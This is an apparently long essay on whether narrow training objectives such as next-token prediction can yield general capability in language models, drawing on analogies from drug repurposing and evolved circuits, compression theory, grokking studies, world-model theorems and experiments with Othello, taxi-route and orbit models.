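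The searches that produced the evolved circuits and metabolic networks checked only the result and left the inner workings free, so workings that were good enough for the required job could also do other things. Training also leaves the inner workings free, since no engineer decides what each of a model's weights is for. This analogy therefore passes Bartha's first test, and it passes the second unless a difference between such searches and training turns out to be critical.

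Neither Hesse's conditions nor Bartha's measure exactly how strong an analogy is. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule could, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme.

### The objections

A common objection to product examples is that the users supply the ingenuity. It took a person to find that a fork can scrape pans, or to notice thalidomide's effect on a leprosy patient. Andriani and colleagues accept much of this. An earlier study of the drugs approved in 1998 found that users, rather than manufacturers, had discovered most of the new uses. In *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who turn IKEA furniture into other things, the users' contribution looks even larger. The paper argues that people are better at finding new uses when they start from a problem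 and look for something to solve it than when they start from the product, because they are less fixed on the product's normal role.

The objection is only partly right about drugs, because Sheskin discovered thalidomide's effect on that complication of leprosy but did not create the effect. It is much stronger for general-purpose parts. The Magic construction calculates only because people who knew how a Turing machine works arranged the cards accordingly, and the 4004 needed a programmer for every new job. But the objection doesn't apply to Layzell's radio, since no user was looking for one, or to the metabolic networks, which could live on a new food even if nobody discovered that they could.

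How much credit a language model's user deserves for the result depends on how much of the answer was already in the request. Someone who asks for a French translation of a letter has supplied no French. A long prompt that gives the method step by step is more like a program, so the user deserves much more of the credit.

Another worry is that people remember the successes and seldom write about the many products with no interesting second use. The best way to address this is to choose cases before looking at the results, as Andriani and colleagues did with drugs. Their finding that 46 of 83 drugs had no exaptations is as important as the 42 per cent. But drugs may be unusually versatile. The same chemical signals serve many organs in the body, and US doctors may prescribe approved drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved, which accounts for about a fifth of US prescriptions. Andriani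 and colleagues expect that many new functions in other industries also come from exaptation, but call this speculation.

Barve and Wagner also answer the worry, since they report all 500 networks in their sample, including the 4 per cent that could live only on glucose. There is no such count for chips. For games, Churchill and colleagues cite earlier work finding that almost every game people actually play is too limited to contain undecidable positions like those in Magic. Accidental generality therefore seems rare among games.

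The strongest objection is that a second use doesn't make something general. Thalidomide may treat many diseases, but it does nothing else. The average glucose network could live on about 5 of the 49 other foods, often ones similar to glucose. The radio circuits gained one ability but never properly acquired the one Layzell wanted. Like the fork that scrapes pans, these examples don't refute premise 3, which rules out only abilities *much wider* than the task.

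Programmable chips are the exception. A 4004 with enough memory could perform any kind of calculation, though slowly. A sceptic can fairly reply that its engineers intended it to be programmable, so it isn't a case of a narrow design producing a general result. But the sceptic then has to consider how a system works as well as what its customers wanted it for, because anyone judging the 4004 by Busicom's order alone would have expected only a calculator part.

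The final objection is that designed parts differ from trained ones. Bird and Layzell contrast engineering with what they call tinkering. Engineers divide a product into parts with separate roles and insulate them from each other to prevent side effects. Evolution uses whatever is available and often puts old parts to new uses. For example, bones that supported the gills of fish later helped to hold up the jaw, and their descendants now carry sound through our ears. A toaster can't play chess partly because its engineers left out whatever toasting didn't require.

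This objection also weakens the sceptic's case. Premise 3 seems obvious largely because most things around us, like toasters, stay as narrow as their makers intended. If designed products are a poor guide to trained systems, we can't infer much about language models from either toasters or Viagra.

Trained networks are closer to evolved circuits, but they still differ in important ways. Bird and Layzell argue that only a physical system can develop a truly new sense, as the radio circuits did, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance what can affect the things inside it. Language models are trained in software, so by this argument a model could never learn to pick up radio waves, however useful they were for prediction. But the argument doesn't limit what a model can do with the text it receives, so a sceptic could not use it to show that a model trained on physics lectures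 won't learn physics.

The amount of selection also differs. Each metabolic network had to pass one test on one food, while pre-training scores a model on trillions of tokens from texts about almost everything. Barve and Wagner's results suggest that a larger system with more varied requirements should have more extra abilities. But cells use the same few chemical pathways for many foods, which is why a network that can use one food can often use others. To learn whether the tasks in a large collection of text overlap in the same way, we would have to study text and neural networks rather than metabolism.

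The table summarises how far each objection applies.

| Objection | New uses for finished products | General parts | By-products of a blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users supply the ingenuity | Partly true: users find the effect but don't create it | Mostly true: someone has to write the program | False: no user is involved |
| We remember the successes | Answered for drugs: 46 of 83 had no exaptation | Unanswered for chips; generality is rare in games | Answered for metabolism: 96 per cent had an extra ability |
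| A second use is not generality | True | False for programmable chips | True of the circuits and metabolic networks |
| Designed parts differ from trained ones | True | True | Mostly false, though the kind of search differs |

Blind search is therefore the closest comparison to training. It suggests that when a process selects only for results, we should expect the product to have some abilities that nobody aimed for, most of them close to the required one. Surplus capabilities are then unsurprising in a model trained to predict text, but the comparison doesn't make general capability probable, because neither the circuits nor the metabolic networks developed anything close to it.

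Intel's engineers chose a general processor for the 4004 because it met a narrow demand more easily than a set of specialised chips would. A search could likewise settle on a general method without anyone planning it, if that method is the easiest way to score well on its training task. Natural selection seems to have done something like this with the human brain. With the radio circuits, however, the easiest way to score well was a trick that worked in only one room.

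## When a narrow task rewards a general solution

For a small enough task, we can work out whether a general method is the easiest way to score well. Suppose a training text contains sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, such as 47 + 38 = 85, and a model has to predict the answers. It could store the answers in a table or learn to add.

There are 10,000 possible sums and 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198. Each answer takes log₂ 199 bits, or about 7.64, so the full table takes about 76,000 bits. The method children learn at school is much shorter. It needs the sums of every pair of single digits, which take about 425 bits, and some instructions for carrying. Suppose the whole method takes 500 bits. A table of 65 answers takes about the same, so the method is shorter than a table if the text contains more than about 65 different sums.

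The table becomes impractical for longer numbers. Storing the sum of every pair of numbers below a million would take about 2.6 terabytes, while the rule would hardly grow, because it repeats the same steps for each column.

Even a simple rule may take a long time to appear in training. Suppose a two-digit sum occurs once in every million tokens. A model that can't add, and guesses evenly among the 199 possible answers, has a loss of 7.64 bits on each sum. Learning the rule therefore lowers its average loss by at most 0.0000076 bits per token. Early in training, almost anything else the model could learn would lower the loss by more, so gradient descent does little to push it towards addition. But a trillion tokens would contain a million such sums, and predicting them all correctly would lower the model's total loss by more than 7 million bits.

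A complete table would save nearly as much, though. Training scores a model's predictions and not the space it uses, so a model that has stored all 10,000 answers scores as well as one that can add. The rule helps with sums the model hasn't seen before. A model that memorises loses 7.64 bits the first time each sum appears, or about 76,000 bits in total, while one that works out the rule after 65 sums loses about 500. These totals are the same as before, but they now measure poor guesses instead of storage.

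The example suggests four conditions that favour a general solution:

- The cases are varied. A thousand repeats of the same 20 sums would not justify a 500-bit rule, because a table needs each answer only once.
- The cases come up often enough for better answers to make a noticeable difference to the loss.
- The rule is cheap compared with the list it replaces. The names of capital cities follow no rule, so a model has to memorise them.
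- Training can reach the rule through small improvements. Noticing that 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 have the same answer nearly halves the table, and noticing that two even numbers have an even sum saves one bit per guess.

Learning to add is still far from general capability, which requires rules that serve many different tasks. Addition, for example, is used in invoices, recipes and cricket scores. If 50 kinds of text each supply one sum in every 50 million tokens, together they supply one in every million, and a single rule covers them all. Learning a separate rule for each kind of text would take 25,000 bits in total. Varied text therefore exercises many skills and also favours whatever those skills have in common.

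### Prediction as compression

The example can measure storage and prediction errors in the same unit because predicting a text well and compressing it well are the same problem, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains. A method called arithmetic coding connects the two by turning any model that gives probabilities into a file compressor.

The method divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, A might get the part from 0 to 0.45. When A occurs, the program keeps that part and divides it again for the next symbol. If the next letter is I, with a probability of 0.6, the program might keep the part from 0.09 to 0.36. At the end, a short binary number inside the remaining range identifies the whole text, and anyone with the same model can reverse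 the steps.

A likely text leaves a wide range, which a short number can identify. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. This is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits, so a lower loss makes the file shorter.

Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained almost entirely on text. It shrank pieces of photographs to between 43 and 48 per cent of their original size (the paper gives both figures) and recorded speech to between 16 and 21 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, shrank the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for audio, shrank the speech to 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla compressed the data by picking up patterns within each 2,048-byte piece, without further training.

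This surplus capability is unusual, since nobody would train a text model to compress photographs. But it shows only that Chinchilla could predict the brightness of the next pixel fairly well, not that it could recognise what was in the picture. The training objective alone was not enough to produce this capability. A small network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its size but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

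The comparison with PNG also leaves out the size of the model. Opening the compressed file also requires Chinchilla, whose 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while each test file was one gigabyte. With the model included, the compressed version is about 140 times as large as the original. Delétang and colleagues found that larger models become worthwhile only for larger datasets, just as the rule for adding becomes worthwhile only after 65 sums.

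In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that makes this trade perfectly. It considers every program that could be producing the data and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2^−*L*, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Its total loss exceeds that of any *L*-bit program it considers by at most *L* bits. If one of the programs is the 500-bit rule for adding, not knowing the rule at the start adds at most 500 bits to the predictor's total loss, however long the text is.

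No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. An ideal compressor is guaranteed to find general rules wherever they are the shortest explanation, but that guarantee doesn't show that gradient descent comes anywhere near the ideal.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, rules out a general learner. According to the theorem, if we average over all possible problems with yes-or-no answers, every learning method gets 50 per cent right on examples it hasn't seen, which is no better than guessing.

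The theorem has a simple proof. For any example the learner hasn't seen, each possible problem in which the answer is yes can be paired with one that matches it on all the examples seen so far but in which the answer is no. The theorem gives both problems the same weight, so whatever the learner guesses will be right in one and wrong in the other.

The same reasoning applies to the table of sums. There are 199^10,000 ways to fill its 10,000 places with numbers from 0 to 198, and only one of them is addition. On average across all these tables, seeing 9,999 entries doesn't help predict the last one. But people rarely need to predict tables filled in at random.

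*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Almost all possible data is incompressible. Among bit strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The theorem averages over all possible problems, so almost all the problems in that average have no pattern to learn. In contrast, a trained network can often compress the correct answers in a real dataset far below the length that random answers would need.

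They also found that networks favour simple patterns even in kinds of data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertisement clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks fitted the true answers more easily than random ones. GPT-3 strongly preferred number sequences that came from short formulas, and so did similar untrained networks.

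The theorem thus allows for general ability in a world whose problems share enough structure. Goldblum and colleagues do not show that a single trained model will be good at everything, because they trained most of their networks separately on each dataset. A preference for simplicity also leads networks to learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule when the shortcut is simpler, as in the pictures of stars and moons.

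### When training finds a rule

Networks are not ideal compressors, so researchers have directly studied when networks learn a rule and when they memorise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) examines grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The paper assumes that training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. The theory therefore predicts a critical number of examples, corresponding to the threshold of 65 sums, above which the general method needs smaller weights than memorising and so incurs a smaller penalty.

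*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the trade-off for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network has to predict the next colour. A network that has memorised the urns can work out which one the balls came from. A network with the general method uses only the counts of the colours drawn so far, which also works for urns it wasn't trained on.

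Memorising predicts the training urns better than counting does, so it is surprising that networks ever learn to count. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by scoring each strategy on its prediction loss and complexity combined. The network memorises when there are few urns, because memorising is then both simple and accurate, and counts when there are so many that memorising becomes too complex. Their formula has only three adjustable numbers, yet it predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

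For intermediate numbers of urns, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising, because with enough training, memorising's more accurate predictions outweighed its extra complexity. The time before the switch grew faster than the number of urns. A general solution can therefore be temporary. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a general solution also disappeared in another task, where the network ended up with a mixture of the two strategies. It also found that the competing strategies could help each other develop.

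*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats the outcome as a race between learning the rules and memorising the examples. It studies diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on artificial data with hidden rules. A model trained on 256 examples produced valid data only by copying them, while one trained on 16,384 learned to produce valid new examples before it began to copy. Memorisation began after a time proportional to the number of examples, so a larger dataset gave the model longer to learn the rules.

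*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) adds that a more complex rule takes longer to learn but hardly changes how long memorising takes. In one of its runs, a network learned the rule after about 119,000 steps and began memorising after about 492,000. Larger networks did both sooner, so the gap didn't necessarily widen. When a rule is complex and there are few examples, a network is thus likely to memorise the examples before it learns the rule.

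A network that learns a general rule first may still switch to memorising later. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that, above some critical variety of tasks, a network keeps the general solution and never switches. This is still a hypothesis, tested by measuring how long small networks took to switch. If it holds, training on broad text should help a model keep general solutions. A language model that sees most of its text only once or twice also has little opportunity to memorise it, unlike the networks in these experiments, which saw the same examples or tasks repeatedly.

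Real text calls for both rules and memory. English verbs usually form the past tense by adding "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a simplified version of this problem. Most of their training examples follow one rule, and the others have random answers that the model must memorise. They prove that some models with spare capacity can both learn the rule and memorise the exceptions. In others, the best setting for learning the rule makes the model forget some of the exceptions. Their mathematics covers much simpler models than transformers, but in an experiment with images, deeper networks handled the conflict between learning the rule and memorising exceptions better.

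A network that memorises can also differ from a table of independent entries. When Attri and Guth (2026) gave images random labels in *Memorization in image classification*, networks could memorise a larger training set with fewer presentations of each image, even though the labels shared no pattern. In a table, adding entries would not make the others easier to store. But networks that had memorised the same labels disagreed about new images, unlike networks that had learned a real pattern, so the memorising networks had no general solution in common.

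### Rules that training can't reach

In all of these experiments, training could find the rule. Some rules are practically impossible to find this way, even when they are short and the data is plentiful. One example is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of them contains an odd number of ones. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, cites proofs that gradient descent and similar methods need a number of steps that grows like 2^*n* for a string of *n* bits, which is about a million billion steps for 50 bits.

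As with Yudkowsky's list of hashes, a partial solution does not improve performance. A network that has found all but one of the hidden bits still does no better than chance, so the loss does not show that it is close.

Malach shows that intermediate steps can let a simple predictor learn a task it can't do in one step. For example, a predictor that can only check whether a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough can't tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. But it can learn to do so when the training text first records a 1 for two ones and a 0 otherwise, and then gives the answer. The predictor gets the first result by checking whether the bits add up to 2. That result becomes an input for the next step, in which the predictor adds the two bits, subtracts twice the first result, and checks whether the total is 1.

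Malach uses this to prove that even such a simple predictor can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of training texts. The texts must show the intermediate steps, and some predictor of the chosen type must be able to predict every token correctly. For parity, the number of extra tokens then grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

He also trained a simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out every step of long multiplication. The network was tested on pairs of numbers it hadn't trained on, so it could not simply have looked up the answers. It got the whole answer right 96.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, the leading model then, scored 5.3 per cent.

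This theorem is a serious problem for the view that next-token prediction itself makes general ability impossible. If some efficient computer program could be generally capable, a next-token predictor could learn to do what it does, given the right texts. Malach draws this conclusion, but adds that the texts might be extremely long. They would also have to set out the program's intermediate calculations, and nobody could write such texts without already having the program or an equivalent. His multiplication network learned a general rule for four-digit numbers and could do nothing else.

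Ordinary text often leaves out the steps, as the transcript of the physics professor leaves out the thinking. But the web also contains worked solutions, proofs and commented programs that show them. A model trained by reinforcement learning can also write its own steps and be rewarded when they lead to the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover this method, which requires the model to reach some right answers by itself, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

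### What better prediction does for other tasks

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) prove that, for some tasks, a rule that helps a model predict text must also help with the task. They consider classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. One can turn this into prediction by adding "This movie is" to the end of the review and asking whether the next word is more likely to be "good" or "boring".

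They call a task *natural* if the true probabilities of the next word are enough to solve it. More exactly, someone must be able to multiply each word's probability by a fixed weight, add up the results, and classify the text from the total with only a small error. For such a task, Saunshi and colleagues prove that

error ≤ τ + √(2*B*²ε / γ).

Here τ is the error that would remain with perfect probabilities, and *B* is the largest weight on any word. The *excess loss* ε is the model's average prediction loss minus the lowest possible loss. The last quantity, γ, measures how well the training text covers the texts in the task. If film reviews are a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001.

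Because of the square root, the excess loss has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the second part of the bound. Suppose τ is 0, *B* is 1 and the excess loss is 0.02. If the training text consisted only of film reviews, the bound would be 0.2. If reviews were a thousandth of the text, the bound would be over 6, which is too large to guarantee anything. The excess loss would have to fall to 0.00002 to bring it back to 0.2. The condition about frequency matters here because a model could make all its mistakes on a rare kind of text and still have a low average loss. Saunshi and colleagues note that real errors are probably spread more evenly, and prove a better bound for that case.

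They tested the idea with a small version of GPT-2. A simple classifier that used the model's probabilities for at most 30 words correctly judged 82.6 per cent of sentences from film reviews, and adding a suitable prompt raised this to 85.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4 per cent without the prompt.

The theorem applies to any model with a low enough loss, however the model works inside. This makes it reliable, but it doesn't explain how training achieves the low loss. It covers only classification tasks that are already nearly prediction problems. It therefore supports a modest kind of transfer, from predicting text to answering questions whose answers the next word would reveal, and doesn't extend to tasks such as proving a new theorem or running a business.

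### World models in general agents

Two other results concern what a system must have learned if it is already good at many tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A world model here means an estimate of those probabilities.

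They prove that anyone can extract such a model from a competent agent just by giving it goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the door opens on 70 per cent of pulls, a good agent will aim for more than *k* when *k* is 50 and for at most *k* when *k* is 90. It will switch somewhere near 70, so we can estimate the probability by trying different values of *k*, without touching the lever.

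The accuracy depends on how good the agent is and how long its plans can be. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence, and suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For an outcome with true probability *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and 0.007 when *n* = 10,001. An agent that succeeds at very long tasks must therefore have learned its environment accurately, even if it fails fairly often.

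When *n* is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove that a different method would not fix this. An agent whose goals must all come true on the next step can be perfect without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

Neither theorem applies directly to next-token prediction. It sounds short-sighted in this way because the loss depends only on the next token, but a model in pre-training doesn't choose actions to reach goals. It also has to give the probabilities themselves, so it is already a model of how text continues, and the dispute is over whether it also models what the text is about. The theorems are more relevant to reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model acts and has to plan several steps ahead.

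For the dispute about narrow training, the most important detail of the proof is that the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, only at a small set of simple either-or choices like the one about the lever. If it is good at those, its choices encode the information needed, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Of these results, this comes closest to proving that a narrow task can require general knowledge. But it shows only that the information is in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The knowledge is also general only within one environment, so mastering a warehouse would not teach an agent about law.

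Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and to agents that can handle far fewer goals. Random choices make the extracted model less accurate, but the agent must still learn one.

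In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep the same goal while their environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment she hasn't dealt with before. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment.

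They suggest that this could explain how general competence arises from narrow training. An agent trained for reward in many environments needs a causal model to do well, and it could use the same model for other tasks in those environments. But they add that needing a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. The data may not contain enough information. For example, records of which patients had a symptom and which had a disease may fit equally well whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. Broad text has an advantage here because it includes reports of experiments in which someone changed one thing and recorded the effect on the other.

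## Experiments on systems trained for one task

Researchers train a network on one task, then test whether it has learned anything else. Small networks give the clearest results because the researchers know everything in the training data.

### Boards, streets and planets

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change several of them.

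In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games. Each game was a list of moves, such as E6 or F4, that a program had picked at random from the legal ones. The model's only objective was to predict the next move. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no built-in board or rules, and nothing rewarded it for winning. It received the 60 playable squares as 60 different tokens, with no indication of which squares were neighbours.

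In games it hadn't trained on, the trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model. The trained model hadn't simply memorised games. Every game starts with one of four opening moves, and when the researchers removed all games with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

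A model might achieve this with many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. To look for a board inside the model, Li and colleagues used *probes*. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white from the numbers the model computes partway through its calculation. The researchers train the probe on some positions and test it on others. If it predicts well on the test positions, the model's internal numbers must contain information about that square.

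The simplest probes, which only add up weighted inputs, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more complex ones were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The researchers also tried probes on an untrained model, to test whether the probes themselves were computing the board from traces of the moves. These were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so most of the information must have come from training.

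The model could contain this information without using it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, then let the calculation continue. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore some of the original information. The list of moves stayed the same, but the model's predictions now matched the altered board. Across 1,000 tests, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the change, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered boards. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

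Later studies strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes work on the same model if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them.

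Li and colleagues' Othello experiment refutes the claim that predicting tokens can teach a model only surface patterns. But it is modest evidence of broad capability, since a model can hardly predict legal moves without keeping track of the discs. The model's representation of the board helped with the training task, and the experiment did not show that the model could use it for anything else.

Some tasks don't require a model to keep track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without any record of the game. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, in which a model should allow the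 same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

They tried this test on models of taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by the compass direction of every move. One model trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random. For new pairs of places, all three produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The first found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

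On the stricter test, however, the three models scored only 10, 5 and 50 per cent. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Random errors alone couldn't explain this, because correct routes with such errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

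The weakness showed when the researchers forced the models to take random detours. With detours on 1 per cent of moves, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With detours on 10 per cent of moves, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-route model still completed 74 per cent of its routes when 75 per cent of moves were detours.

A map reconstructed from a model's directions can't show whether the model's internal map is wrong or the model has lost track of the taxi's position on a correct map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal numbers at least 90 per cent of the time. They also changed these numbers to represent an intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent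 of 200 tests, the model then gave the move that leads from that intersection to the destination. When they substituted a random intersection, the model gave that move only 8 per cent of the time.

The model made mistakes because it stored more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate. Training routes began nine moves from the destination, but routes in the test used to reconstruct the model's map typically began 32 moves away. On long routes, the signal for the taxi's position sometimes became so weak that the model moved as if the taxi were somewhere else. Artificially strengthening this signal raised the model's success rate on a severe detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

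Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong about the random-route model's map, though right that its navigation was unreliable. Their verdict on the other two models holds up better. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1 per cent in the other. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed their tests but one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and shortest routes don't meet the condition about varied cases. They leave out most of what could happen, so a model can predict them well without learning the whole board or map.

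A law of physics is further from the training task than a map, because a model might predict what happens without learning why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is a perfect match.)

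The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. A model that already calculated forces should have needed only a few examples, but this model's predictions were poor.

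The researchers also used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one group of solar systems, the formula it found for the model's predicted forces was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. It found a different wrong formula for each of four other groups. The method was able to recover the correct law, because the software found Newton's formula every time it was applied to a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

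Models trained on Othello showed a similar limit. When fine-tuned to report the colour of every disc, they often gave a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Information that a probe can find is therefore not always in a form the model can easily use for a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

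Their model still didn't learn Newton's law when it had 100 earlier positions as input. It learned the shape of the orbit instead, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) but the forces less accurately (about 0.9). When the model had only the last two positions, probes recovered the forces with an R² of 0.999.

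Seeing more positions also made the model's long-range predictions more accurate, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to small errors than calculating forces. Kepler's solution was therefore better for this task. Vafa and colleagues had also left out the pull of the planets on one another, so ellipses could explain nearly all of their data, and training did not require the model to learn anything more. Liu and colleagues got Newton's solution by limiting the model to two positions, the exact number Newton's equations need. This shows that an ordinary network can learn the law, but the researchers used their knowledge of it to choose the limit.

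### Abilities further from the task

Researchers at OpenAI found that a network trained to predict characters could tell favourable text from unfavourable text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels marking which were favourable. The network kept 4,096 numbers, called units, and updated them after every character. One of these units tracked how favourable the text was.

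This "sentiment neuron" alone could classify IMDb film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92.30 per cent accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.88 per cent, while the best system of the time scored 94.09 per cent. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively. The network probably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion affects many of the words that follow, so tracking it improves the predictions.

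The researchers were aiming for this ability, and chose the Amazon reviews because they wanted a network that represented sentiment well. The ability also depended on the kind of text. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the network did slightly worse than a much simpler method based on common phrases, and it did badly at judging whether pairs of sentences, many of them descriptions of pictures, were related in meaning.

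Two of the three researchers then worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on several tasks without further training. In one, GPT-2 answered questions about a passage at least as well as three of four earlier systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. French translation was a more surprising test, because the researchers had removed non-English pages from the training text. They gave GPT-2 a few sentences with their translations, then a new sentence to translate, as in Gwern's example with GPT-3.

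The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produces "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the machine's six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.54, usually written as 54. It also penalises translations that are too short. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole set of sentences. Even a good translation scores well below 100, because there are many ways to translate a sentence.

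GPT-2 translated poorly. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its command of English helped, but the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5.

The filter had also missed some French. About 10 megabytes remained in roughly 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000, which is as much as about twenty novels. Some of it was French phrases with English translations beside them, so the training text contained examples of translation even though nobody had aimed to teach it. GPT-2 is good evidence that a model can learn something from a tiny fraction of its data, but it is no evidence that a model can translate a language it has never encountered. Researchers later got much better results with GPT-3 by using its translations as a starting point for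 further training. The resulting model scored 42.1 from English into French.

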